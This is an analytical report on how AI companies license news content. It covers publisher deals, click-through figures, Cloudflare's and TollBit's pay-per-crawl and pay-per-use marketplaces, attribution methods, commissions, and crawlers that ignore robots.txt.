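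An experiment in TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) helps explain why news publishers might prefer to sell retrieval. TollBit built web pages showing a code that changed every second, then asked chatbots hundreds of times for the latest code. The answers revealed when each chatbot had last fetched the page. ChatGPT reused a copy for about 30 minutes and Google's Gemini for about 15. Claude was still using its first copy when the test ended after 16 days. A company that needs a fresh copy twice an hour has to keep returning to the publisher, unlike one that has already trained on the publisher's archive.

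Some content sellers now care more about the customers an AI answer can bring them than about a fee for their text. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that puts a button for requesting a quote inside ChatGPT's answers. Someone who asks about plumbers can become a sales lead for Yelp without visiting its site. Kelly expects the Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers. Few local newspapers have comparable products to sell.

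By autumn 2026, the large deals seemed to be coming to an end. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) cites a publishing executive who said in London that talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and the journalist and media consultant Katya Gorchinskaya, who sees the market for deals with model makers as effectively closed. A year earlier, Buttle had written that OpenAI's 18-month run of signings seemed to be over.

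These are impressions rather than counts, and publishers are still signing big contracts. News of Condé Nast's deal with Meta came out a month after Pachal's article. However, many of the recent sellers had already sold to other AI companies, so new deals can keep appearing even while the market is nearly closed to publishers that have never had one. Condé Nast had signed with OpenAI in 2024, News Corp had an OpenAI contract before its deal with Meta, and the Times had sold to Google before it sold to Amazon. The Brazilian newspaper Folha got a new contract from OpenAI in 2026, but it had to sue first.

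### Did the click-through advantage disappear?

In her Brookings article, Radsch writes that publishers with deals started with much higher click-through rates from AI products, but that this "deal premium" had "essentially evaporated" by the end of 2025. According to TollBit figures that Price cites, the rate fell over the year from 8.8 to 1.3 percent for publishers with deals and from 0.8 to 0.27 percent for those without.

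If the figures are taken at face value, the gap in click-through rate between publishers with deals and those without shrank from 8 percentage points to about 1. The ratio fell much less, from 11 to about 5 at the end of the year, so "evaporation" is a poor description of the change.

The ratio of 11 also compares different quarters. Digiday and TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* both show that the series for publishers with deals starts at 8.8 percent in the first quarter of 2025, while the series for those without starts at 0.8 percent in the second. Buttle reports that in the second quarter publishers with OpenAI deals had almost seven times the rate of those without. If his comparison used the same 0.8 percent, the rate for publishers with deals was about 5.5 percent by then.

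| | First quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a deal | 8.8% | about 5.5% (inferred) | 1.33% |
| Without a deal | – | 0.8% | 0.27% |
| Gap in percentage points | – | about 4.7 | about 1.1 |
| Ratio | – | almost 7 | about 5 |

Between the second and fourth quarters, the rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level for publishers with deals and to about a third for the others. Publishers with deals did lose proportionally more, as Radsch says, but the difference over those months was modest, and both groups shared most of the decline. The figures for the two quarters may not be directly comparable, because TollBit's second-quarter comparison covered only ChatGPT, while Digiday describes the 0.8 and 0.27 percent as rates for AI tools in general.

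TollBit probably calculates its click-through rate by dividing the number of visitors by the number of pages fetched. The term normally means the share of users shown a link who follow it. TollBit can't measure that because it collects its data from publishers' sites, where it can see a crawler fetch a page and a reader arrive but not how often ChatGPT displayed the link. In the second quarter of 2025, it counted one visitor for every 135 pages that AI applications fetched in real time, or 0.74 percent, which is close to the 0.8 percent in the table.

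If that is how TollBit calculates it, the rate can fall while the number of visitors rises. ChatGPT fetched pages from publishers with deals 10 percent more often than other publishers' pages in the first quarter, and 88 percent more often in the second. That change would by itself have cut the rate for publishers with deals, relative to other publishers', by about 40 percent, even if they had lost no readers. Several of these publishers told Buttle privately that their visits from ChatGPT were growing. AI applications' share of all referrals in TollBit's data also rose, from 0.042 percent in the first quarter to 0.102 percent in the second.

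Whether the premium "evaporated" depends partly on what a publisher hoped to get from it. If ChatGPT fetched a publisher's pages a million times, the starting rates would bring 88,000 visitors with a deal and 8,000 without one. The fourth-quarter rates would bring 13,300 and 2,700. If each visit earns two cents in advertising, the deal's advantage fell from $1,600 to about $210. Radsch is right that the premium is now worth little money, but it was never worth much. People Inc. gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, and no plausible number of clicks from ChatGPT would have added much to that.

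The ratio matters more for competition between publishers. Buttle worries that AI companies will decide which news outlets people see by choosing whom to sign. He writes that search engines and social networks also rank publishers in ways outsiders cannot inspect, but at least apply the same algorithm to everyone. If chatbots replace much of ordinary search, a fivefold advantage could strongly affect which publishers survive.

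Nobody has shown, however, that the deals cause all of this advantage. TollBit suggests that OpenAI may give its partners' names and logos the best positions, and that each partner lost prominence as more publishers signed. This might explain some of the early fall, but it is a weaker explanation for the second half of 2025, because OpenAI had almost stopped signing publishers by then. Publishers with deals are also mostly famous brands, whose links readers might click more often anyway. To separate the effect of a deal from that of a famous brand, one would have to compare the same publishers' rates before and after they signed.

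Radsch's broader point, that deals do not protect publishers from losing traffic, is correct. Most of the visits at risk come from Google, and a contract with OpenAI or Amazon does not stop Google from showing an AI Overview.

### Why most publishers have no deal

Radsch lists local newspapers, publishers in languages other than English, and specialised outlets among those left out. Language seems to matter less than size. The Reuters Institute names Axel Springer in Germany, Prisa in Spain and Le Monde in France among the publishers with deals, and Folha and Mediahuis have since joined them. Buttle probably describes OpenAI's deals most accurately, as leaning heavily towards large, English-language publishers of premium journalism, with small, independent and non-English outlets mostly missing out.

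AI bots still scrape the excluded publishers' work. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* describes TollBit data from 3,906 publishers for the first half of 2026. AI bots scraped the median European site four times as much as the median North American one. European publishers received one visitor for every 179 visits by AI bots, a rate more than three times worse than in North America. TollBit's data do not explain the difference.

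Small publishers lack deals partly because contracts are expensive to negotiate. Suppose AI companies fetch the small-town newspaper's pages a million times a year. At $0.001 a page, that is worth $1,000, which is less than the legal fees for negotiating a contract. A contract with News Corp may take longer to negotiate, but it covers many titles and a huge archive. Buttle expects AI companies always to prefer a few large partners for this reason, which leaves room for marketplaces that offer every publisher the same contract. He adds that new publications need scale to get a deal and may not reach it without one.

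AI companies also have less to fear from a small publisher's lawyers, because a copyright case against OpenAI can last for years and few local newspapers could pay for one. Folha could, and its lawsuit ended in a commercial agreement. Nine American regional newspapers under common ownership have sued OpenAI and Microsoft too, according to Tobitt's list. Independent local papers without a wealthy owner are the least able to threaten a lawsuit.

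Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are under the most pressure. Large publishers have lawyers, and many small ones mainly want people to find them, so a mention in ChatGPT may be worth more to them than a fee. Medium-sized publishers lack the lawyers, and being discovered is not enough to support them. This complicates Radsch and Montoya's picture of a single unpaid majority, because some of these publishers may not want to charge at all.

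An interviewee in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* says that European Union law entitles journalists to part of what press publishers earn from certain licences. This entitlement helps only journalists whose employer has a deal.

### Sag's argument that licensing cannot scale

Radsch attributes the exclusion of most publishers to how market power is distributed. Sag's explanation, at least for training, would apply even if AI companies had no market power.

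He argues first that one work adds very little to a model. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, so removing one article, or even one newspaper, makes almost no difference. One article is therefore worth close to nothing to a developer, who would have to spend real money to find its owner, agree terms and pay for it. A contract makes sense only with companies that hold clear rights to very large collections, and there are few of them. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley describes the present market similarly in The European, saying that training licences are largely limited to well-known news sources and to companies like Getty Images that can aggregate a great deal of content.

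Sag then argues that even the large rights holders do not have enough text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write. The Times first appeared in 1851, so at that rate its entire archive would equal less than 0.06 percent of Llama 3's training data. Sag concludes that no one could train a leading model on licensed and public-domain works alone, though he does not think this settles whether training without permission is legal.

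Even if Sag had underestimated the Times's output by a factor of ten, the answer would still be more than 30,000 years. But volume is a crude measure of value, because developers filter and weight their training data, and a page of edited reporting may improve a model more than a page of forum posts.

A more serious problem with Sag's argument is that individual texts can have almost no value even when the whole collection has a great deal. Removing one newspaper from a model's training data would hardly change the model, but removing all professional journalism might make it noticeably worse. A developer that negotiates with one publisher at a time only has to consider what that publisher adds, but if all the publishers negotiated together, it would have to consider losing everything they produce. So Sag's argument explains why direct deals leave most publishers out, but it does not show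 that their work as a whole is worthless to AI companies.

It also applies much less to retrieval. Sag accepts that there is a plausible case for licensing systems that quote or closely paraphrase an article they have just fetched. If only one newspaper covered the school board meeting, an AI system needs that newspaper's story to report the vote, whereas in training the same story is one of billions of interchangeable pieces of text. The move towards retrieval in Kelly's list could therefore in principle help small publishers, if someone makes the payments cheap to administer. Low demand would still be a problem, because few people ask about any one town's school board.

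This disagreement affects which remedies might help. If the main obstacle is the cost of making thousands of small contracts, a standard contract could bring in many more publishers. If the main obstacle is publishers' weak bargaining power, a standard contract will make it easier for them to sell, but at a very low price. Direct deals may also create a barrier for buyers. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) raises the concern that only a few large AI companies will be able to afford good data.

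### Is the market just young?

Smith is more hopeful. She argues that licensing text for AI is difficult because the market is new and uncertain, and that nothing inherent prevents publishers from doing it on a large scale. AI companies are still working out what their products will do, so they struggle to say what rights they need. Publishers can adapt the departments they already have for selling reprints, excerpts and other uses. She writes that it is "early days" and that a system imposed by government could lock in terms before the market matures.

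According to Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026), *Content Superpower*, the UK study of book and journal publishers, found that the market is already established for both training and retrieval. It forecast that the number of publishers active in the market would almost double during 2026. That would be strong growth, but it could still leave most publishers outside the market if few were active to begin with.

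Neither account describes quite the same publishers as Radsch and Montoya's. An academic journal publisher owns a large archive of specialised text that stays useful for years, and Sag thinks licensing can work with concentrated rights holders of this kind. A local newspaper has a small archive, and its stories lose much of their value within days. Growth in academic licensing is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone will pay for local news.

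Smith limits her argument to work that professional publishers produce themselves. She excludes social media posts and reviews, whose owners are much harder to identify and pay. Her argument covers local newspapers, but the deals she cites mostly involve companies such as the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Condé Nast, HarperCollins and the academic publisher Wiley. These deals disprove the claim that licensing is impossible, which was her main target, but they do not show that licensing will spread to smaller publishers. The strongest sign that it might is a different type of agreement, listed by Everything-PR, between the AI company Bria and Smith's own association, which has about 2,200 member publishers.

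The large contracts of 2026 have not so far included many more first-time or smaller sellers than earlier deals did. If the market were simply young, their number would be expected to grow each year. Some publishers that can get direct deals have begun to look for common terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, reports that more than 40 new members joined SPUR, a publishers' coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. One of them was the New York Times, which already had its contract with Amazon.

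## How licensing marketplaces block, price and pay

A marketplace lets a small-town newspaper sell individual pages without negotiating a contract with each buyer. It also has to control access, because few AI companies will pay for a page their crawlers can fetch for free. Several startups told Radsch that a market would be hard to create while content stayed free, according to The Capitol Forum's transcript. Marketplaces can now identify a crawler, quote a price and bill its owner, but there is much less evidence that AI companies want to buy this way.

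### One request for the school board story

Suppose the newspaper runs its site through Cloudflare's network and has joined pay per crawl, a service Cloudflare opened to a limited group of testers in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how the service responds when an AI company's crawler requests the school board story.

Cloudflare first has to identify the company running a crawler. A crawler's requests normally include its name, but any program can send the same name, so Cloudflare could bill the wrong company if it relied on names alone. The AI company therefore creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one, and registers with Cloudflare. It keeps the other key secret and uses it to sign every request. Cloudflare checks the signature against the published key.

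If the request also passes the site's ordinary security rules, Cloudflare admits the crawler free, charges it or blocks it, as the newspaper has chosen. If the newspaper has chosen to charge, Cloudflare withholds the story and returns the price with the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request and agree to pay. It can also state a maximum price in its first request. If the story costs one cent and the maximum is three cents, Cloudflare delivers the page and charges one cent. If the maximum is half a cent, the crawler gets a 402 response.

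Cloudflare records each paid delivery, adds up the charges, bills the AI company and pays the newspaper. It acts as the merchant of record, the business responsible for the sale, so the newspaper and the AI company don't need to sign an agreement with each other. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) adds that publishers manage payments through the payment processor Stripe and can see how many pages Cloudflare has delivered.

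Cloudflare's first version allowed only one price for a whole site, so a newspaper had to charge as much for its weather page as for a scoop. The price was also the same for every use, so an AI company paid as much to answer one question with a page as to train a model on it. Cloudflare said one of the problems it still had to solve was how to offer separate licences for training, search and answering.

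TollBit's system is similar. Pachal describes a gate where a bot can pay the site's price or leave, and TollBit says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. TollBit reported that traffic to this gate rose 732 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. In its next report, TollBit (2025) put the following quarter's rise at around 360 percent. The two rises amount to a roughly 38-fold increase in six months, but the traffic includes all bots that TollBit sent to the gate, whether or not they paid. Much of the growth came from publishers switching the system on.

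### Cloudflare's default block

Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, alongside pay per crawl. According to Weiss and colleagues, the default applied only to training crawlers, and only on domains new to Cloudflare. Existing customers had to turn the block on themselves, so the default covered only part of the roughly one-fifth of the web that Cloudflare serves. *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism* (Radsch, 2026), a paper on Cloudflare's new role, describes the change more broadly, saying that Cloudflare would stop AI bots from scraping the sites it manages unless their owners gave permission.

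A year later, Cloudflare announced broader defaults that would start on 15 September 2026. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* divides AI bots by what they do. Search bots build an index for later questions, agents fetch pages or complete tasks for a person in real time, and training bots collect text for models. On new domains, Cloudflare would block training bots and agents from pages with advertisements but allow search bots. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that existing free accounts would also switch to the new defaults unless their owners opted out.

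Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wants a human to see the page. That works for the small-town newspaper, but a reporter who publishes an ad-free, subscriber-funded newsletter still has to set up a block.

The new rules could also cost a careless publisher a lot of money. Google, Microsoft and Apple each use a crawler that collects pages for both search and training, and Cloudflare applies the strictest relevant rule to such crawlers. A site that blocks training therefore blocks Googlebot too, unless its owner opts out. A newspaper that gets half its visits from Google would lose far more by blocking Googlebot than it could expect to earn in licence fees.

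Most AI crawling still meets no barrier. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), a marketing company's compilation of Cloudflare's public statistics, shows that sites refused 5.9 percent of AI bots' requests with a "Forbidden" code in January 2026, 17.3 percent in October and 13 percent in November. Another 10 percent of November's requests received other errors in the same family, which includes both price quotes and missing pages. So at most a tenth of that month's requests received a price quote, and more than three-quarters received neither a quote nor a refusal.

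Some large publishers are much stricter. People Inc. told Pachal that tens of thousands of different bots try to scrape its sites every day and that it blocks all but 38. Weiss and colleagues argue that such blocking created scarcity, which gave publishers leverage and led to better deals. People Inc. partly fits that account, since it announced a deal with Microsoft in November 2025, after it began blocking AI crawlers. But it also owns famous magazines, and it had signed with OpenAI in 2024, before the blocking. Showing that blocking helped would require comparing People Inc. with similar publishers that left their sites open.

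### Charging for use instead of fetches

In July 2026, Cloudflare began replacing pay per crawl with pay per use. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value". An AI company may fetch the school board story once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it every hour and never use it.

Cloudflare's data also suggest that more than half of the traffic from well-behaved crawlers consists of requests for pages that have not changed. If AI companies paid for each of those requests, they would have good reason to stop. A publisher's income from crawling could then halve even if AI systems used its work as much as before.

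Charging for use has a different weakness. Pachal cites research by the marketing company AirOps, which studied more than 548,000 pages and found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers. At a tenth of a cent per fetch, 1,000 fetches earn a publisher $1. If the AI company pays only for the 150 pages that reach an answer, the price has to rise to two-thirds of a cent per page to earn the same $1. Pachal warns against treating the other 85 percent as worthless, since a source can shape an answer without appearing in it. He cites an Ahrefs study of 1.4 million prompts, which found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand topics but rarely credits it.

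"Use" can also mean several things. The Next Web (2026) reported that Cloudflare now pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. Conroy describes the first two arrangements more precisely. Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays when a publisher's content appears in its search results, even if nobody uses it in an answer. You.com lets an AI agent buy a single piece of premium content when it needs it. The agent accepts the price before reading the piece, so nobody has to estimate how much it contributed.

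Cloudflare announced on 30 September that its pay per use service had reached beta (*Pay Per Use*, 2026). AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. The publisher therefore has to trust a count made by the company that owes it money, whereas under pay per crawl Cloudflare sees each delivery itself. Comparing the reported uses with the crawler's visits would reveal little, because an AI company can use one copy many times without returning to the site.

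Publishers in the Ceramic programme get more information than most publishers have now. They can see the top queries that led to their content, which page and passage appeared, and its average position in the results. The small-town newspaper might learn that people keep asking about bus routes to the new school, which is useful even if the payments are small.

Jonathan Woahn, co-founder of Cashmere, which helps publishers earn money from AI, compares pay per use to Google's pay-per-click advertising. He thinks pay per use can grow just as quickly, but only once the industry can reliably measure contributions, resist fraud and report usage for every query. Buyers could commit fraud by underreporting their use, and publishers could do so by sending AI systems automated questions to generate payments, much as some website owners once clicked on their own advertisements.

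### Dividing the income from an answer

ProRata depends on such measurements more than the other marketplaces do. It runs its own answer engine, shows advertisements beside the answers, and shares half of the advertising income with the publishers whose content contributed to them. If an answer about the school closure earns two cents, ProRata keeps one cent and divides the other among the publishers. If it attributes 60 percent of the answer to the small-town newspaper and the rest to a regional broadcaster, the newspaper gets 0.6 cents. The newspaper would need about 167 such answers to earn a dollar.

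There are several ways to calculate a figure like 60 percent. The easiest is to count the links in the answer and give each source an equal share, but then a source that supplied one date earns as much as one that supplied the whole story. A more precise method splits the answer into claims and looks for the passage that best supports each one. This shows which documents agree with the answer, but the model may have taken a claim from somewhere else.

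A third method tests how much the answer depended on a document by removing it, running the model again and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes. But if the newspaper and the broadcaster both reported the vote, removing either report barely changes that likelihood. Each then appears to have contributed nothing, even though the answer would fail if both were removed.

Economists' standard solution to this problem is the Shapley value, which averages a source's contribution over every possible combination of the other sources. In the example, the newspaper and the broadcaster would each get half. The amount of computation grows quickly, since ten documents have 1,024 combinations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by removing random sets of sentences and fitting a simple statistical model to the results.

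All of these methods can reward the wrong publisher. If the broadcaster rewrote the newspaper's story, the broadcaster's text supports the answer just as well, so it collects half the money even though it sent no one to the meeting. To pay for original reporting, a marketplace would also have to know who published first and who copied whom.

Research on accuracy has mostly tested whether AI systems cite the right sources. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the original articles. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. Later that year, a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of AI assistants' answers about news. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so both figures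 are probably too high for today's products.

Paying publishers by citation can send money to one whose article made no difference to the answer, even when the citation is correct. Wallat and colleagues, in *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between a document that supports a statement and one that the model relied on to write it. A model may write something it learned in training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. In the paper's tests, up to 57 percent of citations did not reflect what the model had relied on.

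None of these studies tests whether 60 percent was the right share for the newspaper. There is no agreed correct share, because the method defines what counts as a contribution. Publishers can still demand that a marketplace disclose its method and apply it consistently. They could also ask for an auditor to remove their documents from a sample of answers and compare the effect with what the marketplace paid them.

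### Tracing an answer to training data

A retrieval system has a list of the documents it gave the model, but measuring the influence of training data means estimating how the answer would have differed if the developer had left the school board story out of trillions of words of text. Testing this directly would require training the model again without the story, which is far too expensive. The effect of one story would also be so small that random variation between training runs could hide it.

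Researchers therefore estimate the effect by calculating how training on a document would have adjusted the model's parameters, and whether that adjustment would make a given answer more likely. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of text, about a hundredth of the text Meta used for Llama 3. They found that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer often did not state the fact. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that did.

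This is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate publishers' pay for training separately for each answer. The newspaper that reported the vote might get nothing, while the money might go to the publishers of documents from which the model learned to phrase sentences about votes.

The Allen Institute for AI released a more modest tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025. It searches the training data of the institute's own models for passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the text was in the data but does not prove that the model's answer came from that text. The tool works only because the institute publishes its training data, which most large AI companies keep secret.

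Radsch wants AI companies to pay for the articles used to train their models as well as the articles their systems retrieve. Current attribution methods cannot measure how much a training article contributed to each answer. A marketplace could instead add a fixed training charge to every payment, or an AI company could pay a lump sum for a whole collection. Either way, the two sides would have to negotiate the amount, because nobody can measure what the articles contributed to the model.

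### What the marketplaces keep

Marketplaces charge very different commissions. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that TollBit takes nothing from publishers and ProRata takes 50 percent. Other marketplaces reportedly keep 15 to 30 percent.

| Marketplace | Share it keeps | Left for publishers out of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TollBit | 0% | $1,000 |
| Others, low end | 15% | $850 |
| Others, high end | 30% | $700 |
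| ProRata | 50% | $500 |

The $1,000 represents different kinds of revenue in different rows. For ProRata, it is advertising income from a product that ProRata builds and runs, and all the publishers whose work is used in the answers share the $500. A commission on page sales covers only connecting buyers with sellers and handling the money. ProRata's 50 percent also has to cover the cost of its product, so it is closer to a shop's margin than to a broker's fee.

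A marketplace that charges publishers nothing has to earn its money elsewhere, most obviously from buyers. If an AI company has $1,000 to spend and pays a 20 percent fee on top of the publishers' prices, about $833 reaches the publishers. A comparison of only the fees charged to publishers would miss this cost.

In her paper on Cloudflare, Radsch writes that the company appears set to take 30 percent of publishers' earnings from the new service. She objects most strongly to this rate, which she compares to the charges of the Apple and Google app stores, Google's advertising technology and Spotify. The figure comes from two people with direct knowledge and from Prince's remarks in a podcast. A Cloudflare spokesperson would not disclose the rate, and the company may end up charging a different one.

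A shared 30 percent rate is weak evidence of monopoly, because the same rate occurs in markets where customers have a choice. Spotify, for example, competes with Apple Music, as Radsch acknowledges. Thirty percent of a small market may not cover the intermediary's costs. If a newspaper sells $1,000 of pages a year, the intermediary gets $300 to cover that newspaper's share of billing, fraud checks and customer support.

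A large and lasting gap between a fee and the cost of the service, including a normal return on investment, would be better evidence that the fee was excessive. Cloudflare's costs are not public, but publishers would pay the commission on top of what they already pay Cloudflare for website services, which favours Radsch's argument. If those existing fees already cover bot detection, the commission should only have to cover the extra work of selling pages.

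Monopoly pricing is harder for now because publishers can avoid the fee. Cloudflare lets a publisher admit a chosen crawler for free and negotiate a separate contract with its owner, and TollBit offers a rival service that is free to publishers. Apple, by contrast, long prohibited app developers from directing customers to cheaper ways of paying outside its store.

Radsch replies that a few large rivals may not be enough. Amazon competes with other retailers, she notes, but still takes an effective 45 percent from the independent sellers on its site. Cloudflare could also raise its commission once publishers depend on it, and moving a site's security and billing to another company is inconvenient. A rate that stayed at 30 percent while sales volume grew and costs per sale fell would be a much stronger sign of market power than the same rate in a trial programme.

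### What price would replace a lost visit?

The price a newspaper needs depends on how many visits it loses each time an AI company fetches a page. If one visit earns two cents in advertising and the newspaper loses one visit per fetch, it would need two cents per fetch. For the newspaper to receive that much after a 30 percent commission, the AI company would have to pay 2.86 cents.

That assumption is too pessimistic, since many people who ask a chatbot something would never have visited the newspaper's site. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews displaced about one visit for every four searches, which would cost the newspaper here half a cent per search. If a chatbot has the same effect and fetches five pages for each answer, each fetch displaces a twentieth of a visit, and the newspaper needs a tenth of a cent per fetch to make up the loss.

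Publishers might prefer to base the price of a crawl on their old exchange with Google, in which two crawls brought one visitor. That made a crawl worth half a visit, or one cent.

| Assumption | Visits per fetch | Newspaper needs | AI company pays with a 30% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fetch costs one visit | 1 | 2 cents | 2.86 cents |
| Google's old exchange | 0.5 | 1 cent | 1.43 cents |
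| A quarter of a visit per answer, five pages fetched | 0.05 | 0.1 cents | 0.14 cents |

The last estimate equals the lowest rate in Prebid's guide, $0.001 a page, so even that rate could replace the lost advertising income if every AI company paid it. But the estimate assumes that the company fetches the page again for every answer. If it uses each copy in ten answers, the newspaper would need to charge one cent per fetch. If half the crawlers pay nothing, the rest would have to pay twice as much. The calculation also leaves out lost subscriptions and the cost of reporting the story.

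A newspaper should not base its price per crawl on the crawl-to-referral ratio, because the crawlers that take the most pages for each visitor they send would pay the least per page. At 1,700 crawls per visitor, the newspaper would need only about a thousandth of a cent per crawl to earn the equivalent of one visit. At 73,000 crawls per visitor, the price would be more than 40 times lower.

### Bots that do not pay

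The Open Markets Institute's figure for bots that ignore robots.txt comes from TollBit, which found that the share rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent "in just one quarter", between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. The rise therefore took less than the six months the institute gives. In March 2025 alone, AI bots ignored robots.txt in more than 26 million fetches on sites in TollBit's network. The share then barely rose, reaching 13.26 percent in the second quarter.

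TollBit's second-quarter report defines the figure as a share of requests. It does not mean that 13 percent of AI companies ignore robots.txt, since one busy crawler could account for much of it. The share can also rise without crawlers changing their behavior, because a bot can break a rule only where a site has written one, and more publishers were writing rules at the time.

TollBit sells protection against these bots, but independent researchers have also found poor compliance. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a large empirical study, concluded that bots obey some instructions and not others.

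In TollBit's newest data, for the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites reached pages that those sites had closed to them (PPC Land, 2026). Page fetchers load a page when a user asks a question, so the figure excludes training crawlers. It is not comparable with the earlier figures of 3.3, 12.9 and 13.26 percent. ChatGPT's fetcher was one of three that reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

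OpenAI and Perplexity say in their documentation that robots.txt may not apply to fetches made at a user's request, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. TollBit counts every fetch of a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy.

The AI companies' argument has some force, because a person may read the school board story in any browser, and software that opens the page for them could be seen as another kind of browser. But the newspaper published the page free because it expected a person to see the advertisements. If the agent reads the story and the person sees only a summary, the newspaper pays to serve the page and earns nothing. That is a reason to let publishers charge agents, though not to treat every visit by an agent as theft.

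The question is becoming more important as agents spread. The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851 percent in a year (Fortune, 2026). The percentage is so large partly because there was little of this traffic before. Training crawlers still made up 67.5 percent of AI traffic in HUMAN's data.

Publishers also lose money to companies that scrape the web and sell access to what they collect. Pachal names Exa, Parallel and Tavily, whose customers include AI developers, advertising agencies and investment firms. Exa charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages, or a tenth of a cent each. A newspaper that charges one cent for a story competes with a reseller that doesn't have to pay reporters and may offer the same story for a tenth of the price.

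Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. complained to Pachal that these companies "do not create things, they resell things". They do provide a service by finding, cleaning and organising pages from millions of sites, but most of what their customers pay doesn't reach the publishers. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion. Even if publishers received half of that, they would recover only a quarter of the disputed $2 billion a year that Radsch says they lose in advertising.

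Parallel was valued at $2 billion after raising $100 million in April 2026, and SEOmator reports that Parallel's crawler increased its share of AI bot traffic from 0.3 percent in July to 6.5 percent in November. TollBit has tracked around 40 scraping services, according to Digiday's *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces*. The lawyer Alan Chapell told Digiday that "the black market is the marketplace". That phrase implies that all scraping is illicit, although the law on much of it is unsettled.

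CJR cites Wikipedia as an example of how free copying undermines a paid service. Wikipedia had offered a paid data feed for years, but AI companies scraped its pages anyway and put a heavy load on its servers. Wikipedia began to secure licensing agreements only after complaining in public, and few local newspapers could attract the same attention.

### What publishers have earned, and who is buying

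No marketplace appears to have disclosed how much it has paid publishers. Marketplaces announce how many sites have joined and how many bots they have blocked, which are measures of supply. In early 2026, the consultant Scott Messer told Digiday that every publisher supports marketplaces but that they "mean nothing until there's real revenue". Weiss and colleagues, who have reason to promote Cloudflare's service, concede that licensing still happens mostly through individual contracts and is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. As evidence that a market has emerged, they cite more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies rather than payments for crawling.

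A rough calculation suggests that per-page income was bound to be small at first. TechRadar reports that TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025. A local newspaper with 100,000 human visits a month would then receive about 3,200 AI visits. If every bot paid, the newspaper would earn about $3 a month at a tenth of a cent per visit, or $32 at one cent. Its human visitors would bring in $2,000 at two cents each. Even if AI visits became as common as human ones, they would earn only $100 at the lower price and $1,000 at the higher one.

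Cloudflare has extended its system to cover agents as well as crawlers. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) described a service that can charge for any web page, dataset or software tool on the company's network and settle payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. In August, Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for access (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). The gateway was in a closed beta by the end of September, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

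Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai, Stocktwits (a social network for investors) and one of Cloudflare's own products as early sellers, and invites other sellers in the United States to apply. None of the early sellers is a local newspaper. An agent may readily pay for live market data or a software tool it needs to finish a task, but it has less reason to pay for an article if another site gives the same facts away.

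The media writer Brian Morrissey, whom Pachal mentions, thinks demand is weak because most content is too easy to replace. An AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe, so thousands of recipe sites compete until the price approaches zero. A school board story is hard to replace, but hardly anybody wants to buy it. Investigations and financial news should do better because they are hard to replace and interest many people.

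By late 2026, some AI companies were paying to use content in answers, mostly on terms they had set. Google and Microsoft were testing payments based on use, although both run AI products that compete with publishers for readers. Cloudflare's Lara Cohen told Pachal that her company was working on a system that would alert publishers when a buyer wanted their content and let them accept, decline or negotiate. That would give publishers some say in the price, but they would still have little bargaining power if the buyer could get the same text from a reseller.

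In November, Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that OpenAI was paying for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed. These hints save OpenAI the cost of fetching unchanged pages again. The payment shows that a leading AI company will buy something from a marketplace operator when it lowers the company's own costs. The payment is not for journalism, and under pay per crawl the same hints would give publishers fewer fetches to charge for.

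## Technology companies that take the traffic and run the marketplaces

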